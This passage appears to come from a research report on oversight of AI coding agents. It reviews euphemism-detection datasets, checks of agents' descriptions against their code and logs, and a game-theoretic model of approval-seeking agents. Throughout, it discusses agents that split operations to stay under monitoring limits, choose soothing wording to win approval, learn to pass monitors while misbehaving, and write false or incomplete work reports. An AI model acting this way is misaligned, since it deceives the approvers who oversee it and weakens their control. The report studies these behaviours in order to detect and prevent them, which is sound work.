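Adding up changes over the whole task doesn't fully solve this, because the agent or its user may also decide where one task ends and the next begins. The software could instead add up all changes to the table in a day. That would catch the phone numbers, but if three employees' agents each made 200 routine corrections, the third would trigger a warning about a bulk change that nobody had made.

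Apple's labels provide a real example of routing. Developers must declare data that an app collects through web pages displayed inside it, but not data collected as users navigate the open web. Xiao and colleagues found 169 apps that passed sensitive data to outside addresses through the phone's browser. One bank's app opened the browser with the user's exact coordinates in the web address, but its label didn't mention location. Some of these developers may not have been trying to avoid the label, but the data left the phone by a route that the definition arguably didn't cover. An agent's operation can similarly fall outside a rule if it goes through a program that the rule doesn't cover.

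Moving the agent's discretion from how it words an action to how it splits the work is still an improvement, because software can't tell from the phrase "tidy up" that a blunter one was available, but it can check the log for three updates to the same column within ten minutes. A careless agent has no reason to split its work to stay below a limit, so a fixed rule should work well for it. An approval-seeking agent could drift towards small batches if its training rewarded actions that went through without a prompt. A deceptive agent that knew the limit could choose small batches deliberately.

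A designer can weaken that incentive by leaving size out of the criterion for the hazard term. "Permanent loss" applies to one record as well as to 41,200, so splitting the customer deletion would only produce 42 descriptions with the same term and smaller numbers.

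## Automated euphemism detection and its datasets

When the software prints "Permanent loss: 41,200 customer records", the agent can still write "Routine tidy-up of stale entries" underneath. The third requirement, an automatic euphemism check, covers this text that the agent writes itself. Computational linguists have been building euphemism detectors for several years, but have trained and tested them on news, web pages and other writing by people.

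### The task

A euphemism detector usually receives a short passage in which someone has already marked a potentially euphemistic term (PET), and classifies the term's use as euphemistic or literal. In *A Report on the Euphemisms Detection Shared Task*, Lee, Feldman and Peng (2022) describe a competition they organised on this task, using "between jobs" as their example. The phrase is a mild way of saying "unemployed" in "This summer, the budding talent agent was between jobs and free to babysit", but it is literal in a sentence that begins "Asked to choose between jobs and the environment".

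A reader can classify both sentences from the surrounding words, since someone who is free to babysit all summer probably has no work. The task depends on the passage containing such clues.

### The corpora

The competition used a corpus from Gavidia, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *CATs are Fuzzy PETs*. They gathered 184 terms from dictionaries of euphemisms, websites for learners of English and similar sources. They then searched for the terms in the American part of GloWbE, a collection of 1.9 billion words of web text, and labelled the results by hand. The finished corpus has 1,965 passages covering 129 terms, with at most 30 euphemistic and 30 literal passages per term. It labels 1,382 of the passages euphemistic, nearly all of them on seven topics:

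| Topic | Passages | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Physical and mental attributes | 387 | "overweight", "disabled" |
| Politics | 279 | "freedom fighter", "correctional facility" |
| Employment | 246 | "lay off", "downsize" |
| Death | 214 | "pass away", "late" |
| Substances | 115 | "weed", "substance abuser" |
| Sexual activity | 68 | "make love", "sleep with" |
| Bodily functions | 51 | "accident", "time of the month" |

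People often disagree about the labels. When five annotators labelled 500 of the passages, they agreed 71.74% of the time on average, and Krippendorff's alpha was 0.415. Yan's annotators reached .88 when they sorted tools by type of action. Some of the disagreement was about meaning, since readers may differ on whether a "freedom fighter" is a violent militant. Some of it concerned what Gavidia and colleagues call commonly accepted terms, such as "venereal disease", which may be a softer expression or simply the term doctors use, much as `git clean` is simply the name of a Git command.

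The corpus also makes part of the task too easy, because 71 of its terms, such as "senior citizen", appear only as euphemisms. A detector can classify them correctly by memorizing the terms, without using the passage.

Other researchers have extended the work beyond English. *FEED PETs* (Lee, Shode and colleagues, 2023) introduced the first euphemism corpora for Mandarin Chinese, Spanish and Yorùbá. *MEDs for PETs* (Lee, Chirino Trujillo and colleagues, 2024) enlarged two of them and measured agreement between native speakers. *Turkish Delights* (2024) added Turkish. *Report on the Multilingual Euphemism Detection Task* (Lee and Feldman, 2024) summarises a second competition, which covered all of these languages except Turkish. The sizes below come from *When Does Language Transfer Help?* (Sammartino, Barak and colleagues, 2025). The agreement figures come from samples of earlier versions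 of the corpora.

| Language | Passages | Terms | Alpha |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 3,098 | 144 | 0.415 |
| Mandarin Chinese | 3,211 | 151 | 0.635 |
| Spanish | 2,952 | 233 | 0.576 |
| Yorùbá | 2,598 | 157 | 0.679 |
| Turkish | 2,436 | 70 | n/a |

### How the detectors work

Researchers score detectors with a measure called F1. For each label, precision (P) is the share of the detector's uses of the label that are right, and recall (R) is the share of the passages deserving the label that get it. Then

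F1 = 2PR ÷ (P + R)

Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for the two labels. The average matters because euphemistic passages outnumber literal ones, making up 276 of the 393 test passages in the 2022 competition. A program that always answered "euphemistic" would have an F1 of 0.83 for that label and 0 for "literal", giving it a macro-F1 of 0.41.

Early methods relied on sentiment, or how positive or negative a text sounds. According to Lee and colleagues, Christian Felt and Ellen Riloff made the first attempt to recognise euphemisms and dysphemisms, their harsh counterparts, by computer in 2020. Their program collected near-synonyms for firing, lying and stealing, then classified each phrase as euphemistic, dysphemistic or neutral. To do this, it used either dictionaries that rate words for qualities such as intensity or the sentiment of the surrounding text. Sentiment helped to classify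 the phrases but was not enough by itself.

Gavidia and colleagues tested the same idea by replacing each euphemism with its direct meaning, for example "low-income" with "poor", and scoring both versions with a language model. On average, negative sentiment scores rose by 54.6% and offensiveness scores by 30.0%. But the negative sentiment score more than tripled for "between jobs" and fell by 8% for "dismissed", so the change in sentiment isn't a reliable sign of a euphemism.

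The substitution test also requires knowing the direct meaning in advance. A dictionary can supply it for "between jobs" but not for "tidy up", which could refer to several operations.

*Searching for PETs* (2022) presents a distributional method, which relies on the fact that words with similar meanings tend to appear in similar contexts. The program picks out phrases in a sentence that are close to a set of sensitive topics. It replaces each phrase with distributionally similar ones that roughly express the direct meaning, then ranks the original phrases by how much replacing them changes the sentiment. Unlike the competition's detectors, it doesn't need anyone to mark the term first. The known euphemism was among its top two candidates in 725 of 1,382 sentences (52%).

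Most competitors in 2022 used transformers, the kind of neural network behind today's language models. They started with a model such as RoBERTa, already trained on a large amount of English text, and fine-tuned it by training it further on the competition's 1,572 labelled training passages. The best score for a fine-tuned model with no other additions was 0.839.

The winning entry, *EUREKA* (2022), scored 0.881. It classified each passage using the model's representation of the marked term rather than of the whole passage. It also used extra training sentences and compared each passage with the five most similar ones in the training data.

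Kesen, Erdem and colleagues (2022), in *Detecting Euphemisms with Literal Descriptions and Visual Imagery*, came second with a score of 87.2%, 0.9 points behind the winner. They gave the model a literal description of each term along with the passage, so it didn't have to infer what the euphemism might stand for. They also gave it generated pictures of the term and of its description. The descriptions improved the results a great deal, and the pictures improved them further.

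Lee and colleagues suggest that scores like these may be close to human agreement, but human agreement on this task is low. A detector that scores 0.88 has learned to reproduce one team's labels, and another team might have labelled many passages differently.

### Terms missing from the training data

Nearly all the terms in the competition's test passages also appeared in its training passages. An agent can easily use a phrase that no detector has trained on, so performance on new terms matters more here. Keh (2022), in *Exploring Euphemism Detection in Few-Shot and Zero-Shot Settings*, measured it by removing some or all of a term's passages from the training data:

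| Training passages per test term | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|
| About 15 (the usual number) | 0.836 |
| 3 | 0.825 |
| 1 | 0.769 |
| None | 0.740 |

The score of 0.740 suggests that the model had learned something general about euphemisms, although Keh couldn't tell what. Three examples were almost as good as fifteen, so a maintainer could probably update a detector with very little work, but someone would first have to notice that agents had started to write "streamline" for "delete".

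Keh also tested the model on whole topics left out of its training. It scored 0.895 on substances, 0.792 on employment, 0.761 on death and 0.615 on sexual activity. It scored 0.480 on bodily functions, but that test had only about 26 passages, nearly all euphemistic, so the figure means little. Lee and colleagues got generally low scores when they held out topics in four languages. Deleting data and sending it to outsiders would also be new topics for such a model, and they seem further from "pass away" and "lay off" than those phrases are from each other.

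The loss can be larger than Keh's average. Biyik, Barak and colleagues (2026), in *When Semantic Overlap Is Not Enough*, divided 71 English terms into two groups, depending on whether Turkish has an equivalent euphemism. On the group with equivalents, a model scored 0.85 if it was trained on that group, but only 0.59 if it was trained on the other. On the group without equivalents, there was no such loss: a model scored 0.62 if it was trained on that group and 0.65 if it was trained on the other. How well a detector handles new terms therefore seems to depend heavily on which terms it was trained on.

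Some of the model's errors look like memorisation. The Turkish for "four-armed" is a euphemism for a coffin, and the model also marked it as euphemistic in a description of a four-armed goddess. A detector that had learned "clean up" as a euphemism for deletion might similarly flag an agent's statement that it cleaned up the indentation in a file.

### Results with newer models

General-purpose language models have changed greatly in the four years since the 2022 scores. Keh tried GPT-3, which scored 0.507 without examples and 0.617 with three. Biyik and colleagues gave GPT-4o a definition of euphemism and no examples, and it averaged 0.75 across English and Turkish. XLM-R, a much smaller model they fine-tuned for the task, averaged 0.77.

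GPT-4o labeled passages "euphemistic" too often. Across the test sets, it applied the label to between 59.2% and 77.0% of passages, when the true share was between 49.4% and 59.0%. In an approval step, the same tendency would produce needless warnings.

Recent expressions are another weakness. *A Comparison of Human and ChatGPT Classification Performance* (2025) includes a comment that uses a catchphrase about "Brandon" that became a coded insult to President Biden in 2021. GPT-4 took the comment to be "cheering on or supporting someone named Brandon".

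GPT-4 and GPT-4o are well behind the models of late 2026, so these results probably understate what a current model could do. A newer model, trained on more recent text, would presumably recognise the insult. But it might not score much higher on the PET corpora, because people disagree about many of the labels.

Updating a small fine-tuned detector may make it worse at recognising the euphemisms it learned earlier. Sammartino and colleagues trained XLM-R on euphemisms in one language and then in another, and its score on the first language usually fell. After training on Yorùbá and then on English, it scored 0.490 on Yorùbá, compared with 0.809 for a model trained on Yorùbá alone. That was an extreme case, because XLM-R had no Yorùbá in its original training data. A company that retrains its detector on new phrases should still check that it recognises the old ones.

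### Code words in content moderation

People who discuss drugs or weapons on sites that ban the subject are often trying to get past a detector, unlike the writers in the PET corpora. If a filter blocks the name of a drug, they switch to an innocent-looking word, and the moderators have to find out what that word is. Lee and colleagues don't count such code words as euphemisms, but research on them comes closer to the case of an agent that adjusts its wording to get approval.

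*Self-Supervised Euphemism Detection and Identification for Content Moderation* (2021), by Wanzheng Zhu and colleagues, finds code words without any labelled examples. According to the summaries by Gavidia and Lee and their colleagues, the method works roughly like this:

1. Start with a list of known terms, such as the ordinary names of drugs, and collect sentences that contain them.
2. Hide the known term in each sentence.
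3. Discard sentences that reveal too little about the missing word. "I really like ___" could be about anything.
4. Ask a language model to fill the remaining gaps, and rank its suggestions by how closely they relate to the topic.

A word that ranks high but isn't on the original list may be a code word. A second task, identification, is to determine which drug the word refers to. Zhu and colleagues found code words that were missing even from the list they checked their results against. Moderators could run the method again on next month's posts, so unlike a fixed list, it can keep up with changing vocabulary.

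Gavidia and colleagues object that the method needs its topics specified in advance, and that it detects inappropriate subjects more than softened language. The second objection hardly matters to an approver, who mainly wants to know whether a sentence is about deleting something.

The bigger difficulty is that a deceptive agent could use a soothing description once and never again, leaving the detector no repeated pattern to learn from. A seller's code word is useless unless buyers understand it, so many people have to use it repeatedly in similar sentences, and the detector can learn from those. By contrast, "tidy up stale customer entries" works best when the approver doesn't realise what it stands for.

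An approval-seeking agent would probably be easier to catch, because training would push it towards the same few phrases. A company could list candidate euphemisms from its own agents by collecting the descriptions of all commands it knows deleted data, hiding the verb in each, and seeing which words a language model puts in the gap. But the original study used existing posts, whose writers weren't reacting to the detector, so its results don't show how long the method would work against writers who were.

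Working out what a code word means remains hard for general models. *Keyword-Oriented Multimodal Modeling for Euphemism Identification* (2025) gives an example in which the model Qwen-VL wrongly took "7" to mean morphine. The specialised system in the same paper did better, and it took 0.32 seconds and cost $0.0004 per sentence. At that price, a company could afford to check every description its agents write. *Beyond Surface Forms* (2026) proposes a way to classify indirect wording for detectors based on language models.

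### Applying a detector to agents' descriptions

None of these corpora consists of descriptions that agents wrote for approvers. The 129 terms in the 2022 corpus don't include "tidy up", "clean up", "prune" or "purge". The closest terms are "getting clean" and "got clean", which refer to giving up drugs.

The corpora include sentences about computing, but as examples of literal use. Gavidia and colleagues label "disabled" euphemistic when it describes a person and literal when it describes features of a machine. Biyik and colleagues illustrate the literal sense with "The firewall and av are disabled", where "av" presumably means antivirus software. The label is correct, because "disabled" is the plain word for software that has been turned off. An approver would want a warning before an agent disabled a firewall, but a euphemism detector would not flag the sentence. A model trained on such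 examples may also learn to treat technical vocabulary as a sign of literal use.

In 2023, Lee and colleagues found some evidence that a euphemism detector may have been using sensitive words as a shortcut, although follow-up experiments didn't confirm this. They listed 22 words for sensitive subjects, including "death", "kill", "job" and "old", and scored each passage by how many of its words were similar in meaning to those on the list. Euphemistic passages usually scored higher than literal ones. But the euphemistic passages that the detector often missed scored only about half as high as the average euphemistic passage, and the literal passages that it often flagged scored unusually high.

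If it was, the shortcut would work badly on agents' descriptions. "Tidy up stale customer entries" contains none of the 22 words, so a detector would lean towards calling it literal. "Clean up temporary files and kill the old job" contains three of them, although in computing a job is a running program, and stopping an old one is often harmless.

Agents' descriptions are also short. Passages in the 2022 corpus average 65 words and usually include a sentence on either side of the term, while Claude Code's specification calls for descriptions of five to ten words. At least one team in the competition found that its detector generally performed better with more text.

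Even a detector that did as well on agents' descriptions as on its own corpus would raise many false alarms. The third-place entry in the 2022 competition had an F1 of 0.914 for euphemistic passages and 0.789 for literal ones. On the test set, these scores correspond to finding 255 of the 276 euphemisms and wrongly flagging 27 of the 117 literal uses. At the same rates, in the hypothetical set of 1,000 "clean up" descriptions with 10 destructive acts, the detector would flag 9 of the 10 and about 228 of the other 990, so roughly one warning in 26 would be correct.

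A current language model could probably fix the vocabulary problem. Biyik and colleagues' instructions to GPT-4o list "death, illness, firing, bodily functions, or sexual activity" as the subjects that euphemisms soften. A designer could replace these with deletion, disclosure and spending, and a capable model can recognize without a corpus that "tidy up" sometimes means "delete". But a better prompt wouldn't supply the facts needed to judge a particular description. The words around "between jobs" usually show whether someone is unemployed, but the words around "stale customer entries" don't show whether anybody has a backup.

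### What a suitable dataset would contain

A corpus for agents would therefore need more than sentences and labels. Each entry should include:

- the agent's description, exactly as the approver would see it
- the literal operation
- a record of what the operation changed, including whether anyone could undo it
- the user's request
- the kind of reader, such as an engineer or a shop owner

The collection should use the same phrases to describe both harmless and destructive operations, because a detector could otherwise score well by memorizing phrases. Wu and colleagues' dangerous tasks and the harmless versions of them would be a good starting point. Researchers could have several agents attempt these tasks and save the agents' descriptions of what they did. The collection would also need blunt descriptions of harmless acts, such as "Kill the stuck process", and official names that sound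 mild, such as `docker volume prune`.

Annotators should label each description twice, first from the words alone and then with the operation and its effect shown as well. Frequent differences between the two sets of labels would measure how much a text-only detector must miss, while general agreement would mean that such a detector is more useful than the argument above suggests. At least three people should label each entry at both stages, because annotators agreed so little on ordinary English.

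Such a corpus needn't be very large. Fifty phrases with 30 destructive and 30 harmless uses each would make 3,000 entries, about the size of the current English corpus. The test set should include some phrases that don't appear in the training data, and it should have a realistic share of harmless descriptions, so that the scores reflect how many false alarms an approver would see. The corpus would also need new entries regularly, because a new version of an agent may use different wording.

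## Checking the prose against the operation

A consistency check compares the description with the operation to determine whether the description is fair, whereas a euphemism detector uses only the description. In the database example, the check would receive "Tidy up stale customer entries" along with the `DELETE` command, so it wouldn't need to infer the operation from "tidy up". It could also catch a plain lie such as "Count customer records from before 2024".

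An account can be true without being fair. "Modify the customers table" is true of the deletion, so a checker that only looked for contradictions would accept it. Most research so far uses a similar standard, based on whether a text and a code change match.

Much of the research on this concerns pull requests, which are proposed changes to a project's code. Each has a title and description that reviewers read before deciding whether to accept the change. Many pull requests are public, so researchers can compare thousands of descriptions with the changes they describe.

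### Pull requests by five agents

Gong, Pinna and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests*, analysed 23,247 pull requests by five coding agents. They gave each a score for how well its description matched its code:

score = 0.3 × scope + 0.4 × file types + 0.3 × task type

The scope part measures whether the length of the description suits the amount of code changed. The file-type part measures whether the kinds of file it mentions, such as tests, were changed. The task-type part measures whether the wording fits the pull request's label, such as "bug fix". File types get the most weight because they give the most concrete evidence. If a description mentions new tests but no test file changed, the description doesn't match the code change.

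Gong and colleagues rated a pull request highly inconsistent if it scored below 0.61. 406 pull requests, or 1.7%, fell below that score. The rate was 0.4% for Devin, 0.8% for OpenAI Codex, 0.9% for Claude Code, 4.5% for Cursor and 8.7% for GitHub Copilot.

The weights limit what the score can flag. If each part runs from 0 to 1, a description that fails completely on file types but is otherwise perfect scores 0.6, which is just low enough to be flagged. One that is far too short for an enormous change but otherwise perfect scores 0.7 and passes. The score also doesn't measure what a change will do, so "Adjust invoice settings" would probably do well on all three parts as a short description of the one-line edit that cut invoice storage from 3,650 days to 30.

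Two annotators classified how the descriptions of 432 pull requests partly or wholly failed to match the code. In 45.4%, the description claimed changes that the agent hadn't made. In 22.0%, it left out significant changes, and in 18.8% it was a placeholder or boilerplate.

Claiming a change that doesn't exist is simply an error, and it makes the agent's work seem larger than it was, while a euphemism makes an act seem milder. Understating scope is the closest of these to euphemism because the reviewer thinks less happened, though the wording may be blunt and the omission accidental.

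These shares don't show how common each kind is among agents' descriptions in general. Of the 974 pull requests that Gong and colleagues annotated, 374 were included because the score had flagged them, and the score detects false claims about files more easily than omissions. Understated scope may therefore be more common than 22.0% suggests. *Code Change Characteristics and Description Alignment* (2026) reports that agents describe individual commits, the saved steps of a change, precisely, but summarise a whole pull request less well than people do.

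Reviewers accepted 28.3% of the highly inconsistent pull requests and 80.0% of the others. Much of this gap comes from Copilot, which wrote 234 of the 406 highly inconsistent pull requests. Reviewers accepted only 3.4% of those 234. Without Copilot, the acceptance rates are about 62% and 82%. Reviewers may have rejected some of Copilot's pull requests because they contained no finished code, not because the descriptions were bad. Gong and colleagues advise reviewers to check that the diff isn't empty and to watch for phrases such as "I'm starting to work on it". The difference in acceptance still remained after the researchers adjusted for the agent, the type of task and the size of the change.

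### How far to trust a flag

Two of the researchers labelled 600 pull requests by hand to test the score. Its precision was 0.742 and its recall 0.548. These figures fit a sample with 42 clearly misaligned descriptions, of which the score flagged 23 and missed 19, while wrongly flagging 8 others.

Precision depends on how common bad descriptions are, and in this sample they made up 7%. Suppose a company's agents write 10,000 descriptions, and assume that:

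- 1% of the descriptions, or 100, are misaligned
- the score catches the same share of these as in the sample, 23 in 42
- it wrongly flags the same share of the rest, 8 in 558
- the researchers' labels were correct

The score would then flag 55 misaligned descriptions and 142 acceptable ones, so its precision would be 55 ÷ 197, or 28%. Its error rates would be unchanged, but there would be many more acceptable descriptions to flag by mistake. The estimate is rough because the false-alarm rate is based on only eight false alarms. The 95% interval for that rate runs from about 0.7% to 2.8%, which would put the precision between 17% and 43%.

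The second and third assumptions are doubtful too. Gong and colleagues stratified the 600 pull requests by score, agent and task to cover the whole range, and low scores were more common in the sample than in the full collection. If they drew at random within each range of scores, the precision could be the same for all 23,247 of their pull requests, but the recall would not. About 301 of the 406 flagged pull requests would be misaligned. If 19 in 569 of the unflagged ones were also misaligned, as in the sample, there would be about 760 more, and only 28% of all misaligned pull requests would have been flagged.

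A company therefore can't use either figure for its own agents. It would have to label a large random sample of their descriptions, because if 1% of descriptions were bad, a sample of 600 would contain only about six bad ones.

Gong and colleagues also tried comparing each description with its code using an embedding model, which turns a text into a list of numbers so that texts on similar subjects get similar lists. It did badly, with an F1 of 0.150. It flagged 60% of all the pull requests, and only 8.3% of its flags in the labelled sample were correct.

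This isn't surprising, because "Archive the old customers" and "Delete the old customers" are about nearly the same thing. Similarity of subject can also make descriptions look better than they are. *How AI Coding Agents Modify Code* (2026), which used a different embedding model, reports an average similarity of 0.94 between agents' descriptions and their diffs and takes this as a sign that the descriptions are generally coherent with the code. People's descriptions averaged 0.93. A measure that gives almost every description a high score may not distinguish well between them.

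### Commit messages altered on purpose

A language model can read the description and the diff together, so it should be able to detect a mismatch, such as a description that says "archive" when the diff deletes. *CodeFuse-CommitEval* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) presents a benchmark for detecting such mismatches, built from commit messages, the short notes that developers attach to each saved change.

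Zhang and colleagues began with 50,000 real commits and had Claude Sonnet 4 alter the messages so that they no longer fitted the code. Each alteration followed one of seven rules, such as naming a file that hadn't changed or swapping "add" for "remove". To check the results, the same model wrote its own message for each commit from the diff alone. They kept an altered message only if it disagreed with the model's message and the original agreed with it. The finished set has 19,967 inconsistent messages and 32,160 consistent ones. People checked 700 of the inconsistent messages and found six that fitted the code.

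The researchers tested six open models: DeepSeek-V3.1, Qwen3-30B-A3B, gpt-oss-20B, Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-Small-3.2-24B and Kimi-K2-Instruct. With a basic prompt, the averages across the six were:

| What the altered message got wrong | Messages | Share caught |
|---|---|---|
| File name | 189 | 73% |
| Component | 5,242 | 69% |
| Added a change that didn't happen | 4,140 | 66% |
| Operation | 6,856 | 66% |
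| Left out significant changes | 176 | 64% |
| Function name | 381 | 61% |
| Purpose | 2,983 | 47% |

Zhang and colleagues state that the models caught 85.95% of the inconsistent messages on average and accepted 63.8% of the consistent ones. They appear to have switched the two groups, because their results for the seven kinds of alteration, weighted by message count, match the lower figures. The models therefore missed over a third of the inconsistent messages and wrongly flagged about 14% of the consistent ones.

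The models varied widely around these averages, with Kimi-K2-Instruct catching 85% and Llama-3.1-8B only 22%. Adding 20 lines of surrounding code lowered the share caught for five of the six models, and so did showing the model two worked examples. These models are old now, and a current one would probably do better.

False purposes were the hardest to catch. In one case, a developer had removed a debugging line because it caused a bug, but according to the altered message, removing it made a measurement more accurate "for improved monitoring". gpt-oss-20B accepted the message under every prompt the researchers tried. When asked to reason step by step, it repeated the false claim as if the diff supported it.

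This weakness matters for approval prompts because soothing wording often describes an action's purpose. "Speed up customer searches" gives a reason for deleting 41,200 records, but the command doesn't show whether that is the real reason. An approver can discount the reason if the prompt states the deletion clearly, so a checker might do better to ignore claims about purpose and focus on what will be deleted.

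The benchmark doesn't directly test for mild wording, since none of its seven rules replaces "delete" with "tidy up". In some of the six faulty examples, the original message said "update" and the altered one said that code had been added or removed. The researchers reasoned that developers could treat these as equivalent, and for a code change they usually can. But a checker that learned this equivalence would also accept "Update the customers table" as a description of a deletion.

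### What the diff doesn't show

Checking a description against the diff can only catch problems that the diff shows. Zhang and colleagues recount how, in 2018, someone added a new dependency to event-stream, a widely used JavaScript library, and described the change in the commit message as a routine update. The dependency contained hidden code for stealing Bitcoin keys. A checker could have objected that the message didn't mention a new dependency, but it would have found nothing about stolen keys in the diff. Similarly, the effect of a command such as `make clean` depends on another file, so a checker that sees only the command can't tell what it will do, and neither can a human approver.

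Many of an agent's claims aren't about code. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that pushed a fix and reported that the live service was "deployed and healthy". A health check had run, but it tested the previous version. No diff could have exposed this error, because the code was fine and the report was wrong about which version was running.

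Yang and colleagues therefore checked reports against the full record of the agent's commands and their outputs. Of 435 reports sampled from real coding sessions, 162 (37.24%) had at least one false or unsupported claim. This is far above Gong and colleagues' 1.7%, but that figure counts only descriptions that scored badly as a whole, while Yang and colleagues counted any report with a single unsupported claim.

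The researchers then gave a checker based on GPT-6 Astra the reports and the records, with instructions built around the kinds of false claim they had found in other sessions. Its precision was 90.93% and its recall 86.98%. When they asked the same model only whether it could find any unfaithful claims, precision was 78.75% and recall 59.71%. They tested both on naturally sampled reports, so the precision doesn't depend on an artificial share of bad reports, though it could change with other agents.

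These are the most encouraging results for any check of this kind, but the checker worked on reports written after the actions. Before an approval, there is no record of the action yet, so a checker could compare the description only with the command. To compare it with anything more, the checker would need a dry run or a trial in a sandbox like the one Caper uses.

Checking each claim also misses whatever the agent leaves out. In *What Coding Agents Leave Unsaid*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested how much a reader can learn from agents' reports. They had a model answer 4,799 questions about the state of 37 coding tasks. It scored 92.7% with the full record and 52.0% with only the reports. In one task, the agent had discovered that changing a password could, in some setups, cause a server error on the user's other devices. Its reports didn't convey this, so checking their claims would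 not have revealed it.

Every summary leaves things out, so omission alone can't be the test. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) found that agents' reports on 5,851 sessions referred to about one action in eleven, and most readers would not want the other ten. A checker needs a list of facts whose absence counts as a fault. For a deletion, the five items of the plain-language rule would be enough. "Delete old customer records" would then fail because it doesn't give a count or mention the backup.

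The list would also have to require enough detail. Two people examined a sample of the information that Xu and colleagues' reader had failed to recover, and judged that more than half of it appeared in the reports but was too vague to answer the question.

### A checker that reads the prose

Anthropic's auto mode hides the agent's prose from its checking model so that the prose can't persuade it. A consistency check can't do this because its model has to compare the prose with the operation.

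Models that judge code seem to be swayed by the words around it. In *Words Speak Louder Than Code*, Shahriar, Cai and colleagues (2026) asked eight models whether pieces of code were safe, changing the context but not the code. All eight models changed some verdicts depending on how the researchers framed the task, what an earlier analysis had supposedly concluded and who had supposedly written the code. Framing had the largest effect. The context mostly made models more or less willing to flag code as unsafe, without making them better at telling safe code from unsafe. Telling the models to ignore the context didn't solve the problem.

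The evidence is mixed. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) cites a 100-sample test in which misleading code comments had no significant effect on the most capable models. It also cites research in which separating unverifiable comments from the code worked better than telling the model to distrust them.

A consistency check can use the same kind of separation in two steps. First, a model receives only the operation and its effects and writes a description of them. A second step then compares this description with the agent's. Zhang and colleagues verified their dataset in much the same way. The agent's wording can't influence the first description, but the second step might still treat "tidy up" and "delete" as equivalent.

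Comparing the agent's description with an independent account of the operation can reveal that the agent has misunderstood its own command. If the agent writes "Remove build files and recompile" but the independent account lists the project's source code among the files to be deleted, the approver learns that the agent doesn't know what it is about to do. The approver would miss this if the designer showed only the independent account.

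## When the writer chooses its words to win approval

An agent whose description fails a check can write another one, and over many tasks, training may favour whatever wording gets through. This suggests a general argument against relying on wording rules:

1. Any wording rule leaves several descriptions of the same action that comply with it.
2. Approvers are more likely to allow the action under some of these descriptions than under others.
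3. A writer shaped by approval will tend towards the description most likely to win it.
4. If an approver who knew the facts would refuse the action, the description most likely to win approval isn't the one that conveys the facts best.
5. Therefore an approval-seeking writer can comply with the rule without being candid.

The fourth premise limits the argument to actions that an informed approver would refuse. If the agent is working on a test copy, "Delete 41,200 rows from the test copy, which refills tonight" is candid and probably the easiest description to approve.

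### Objections to the premises

Some rules leave the agent no choice of wording, as when software writes "Permanent loss: 41,200 customer records" and the agent may add nothing. Most rules leave some choice. Suppose a rule permits 100 sentences, of which 99 are candid and one is soothing. A careless writer that picks at random will use the soothing one 1% of the time, so the rule works well. A writer that seeks approval will tend to choose the soothing one. Banning other soothing sentences does little to stop this writer if the most effective one is still allowed.

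A company can also update its euphemism detector, as moderators do when users adopt new code words. This weakens the second premise for a while, because the known phrases stop winning approval. But if the detector's results affect training, the model can learn which phrases still pass. Researchers have trained models against monitors that read their text and found that a model can learn to pass the monitor while still misbehaving. A company could keep one detector out of training and use it only to measure how its agents' wording changes.

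Training can favor wording that exploits a rule even if the model has never seen the rule. Suppose an agent starts out using candid and soothing wording equally often, and approvers allow 60% of the candid requests and 90% of the soothing ones. If each round of training reinforces wording in proportion to its approvals, the ratio of soothing to candid wording grows by a factor of 0.9 ÷ 0.6 = 1.5 per round. After ten rounds it is about 58 to 1, so the agent uses soothing wording 98% of the time. Real training is less tidy, and the effect occurs only if the reward depends on approval, or on something that itself depends on approval, such as finishing the task. Otherwise, the third premise fails.

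Developers also train models to be honest, and this could outweigh the pressure for approval. In the same example, suppose each approval earns a reward of 1, and an honesty grader deducts P from every description it flags. If it flags a share d of soothing descriptions and a share f of candid ones, candid wording earns more on average when

0.6 − P × f > 0.9 − P × d, which simplifies to P × (d − f) > 0.3

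With a penalty of 1, a grader that flags 50% of soothing descriptions and 10% of candid ones is good enough. But if the grader flags both at the same rate, no penalty is large enough. Honesty training should therefore work on faults the grader can detect, such as a wrong count. It will do less about a slanted choice of unit, such as giving the size of a deletion in megabytes instead of customers.

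### When words cost nothing

Economists have studied how much a biased adviser's words can convey. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) models a well-informed sender whose message influences the decision of a receiver who wants a somewhat different outcome. Such messages are called cheap talk if sending them doesn't directly affect the sender's payoff and the receiver can't verify them.

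A simple version of the model can represent an agent and its approver. Each action has a hazard h, which is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 (harmless) and 1 (disastrous). The agent knows h and chooses a word. The approver knows only the word and chooses a level of caution, a. Their losses are:

approver's loss = (a − h)²

agent's loss = (a − (h − b))²

The approver wants caution to match the hazard, while the agent wants it to be lower by b, say 0.1. Suppose the agent had a separate word for every level of hazard. If the approver took these words literally, an agent facing a hazard of 0.5 would use the word for 0.4. An approver who expected this would add the 0.1 back, which would give the agent a reason to understate further, so words this precise can't keep their meaning.

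Broad words can, because switching to the next milder word would then reduce the approver's caution by more than the agent wants. Suppose the agent writes "minor" for hazards below some cut-off c and "serious" for those above it. The approver's best response to each word is the middle of its range, so c/2 for "minor" and (1 + c)/2 for "serious". At the cut-off, the agent must be indifferent between the words, so its preferred level of caution must lie halfway between those two responses:

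c − 0.1 = c/2 + 1/4, so c = 0.7

"Minor" then covers 70% of the scale. An action with a hazard of 0.65 gets the same word as one with a hazard of 0.05, and the approver responds to both with a caution of 0.35.

A third word wouldn't help. Wolitzky (2024), in *Lecture 4*, derives the cut-offs for a sender who wants the receiver to aim higher. For an agent that wants less caution, the same equation makes each word's range narrower by 4b than the range of the next milder word. With three words and b = 0.1, the ranges would be more than 0, 0.4 and 0.8 wide, which add up to more than the whole scale. In general, the largest number of words that can carry information is the largest whole number N for which

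2N(N − 1)b < 1

Five words are possible only if b is below 0.025. If b is 0.25 or more, only one word is possible, and the approver learns nothing from it. A company could therefore give a biased agent ten grades of hazard word and end up with two useful ones.

The agent also loses from its own bias. With two words, its average loss is about 0.041. If it could commit to reporting every hazard exactly, its loss would be 0.010, because the approver would no longer have to guess. Both the agent and the approver could gain from letting software assign the term.

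Several of the model's assumptions fail for real agents:

- The approver knows the bias and allows for it, so nobody is fooled on average. A real approver may take "minor" at face value, which is worse than merely getting imprecise information.
- The agent knows the hazard exactly, whereas a real agent may never have checked for a backup.
- Hazard is a single number, but a real action can lose data, disclose it and cost money.
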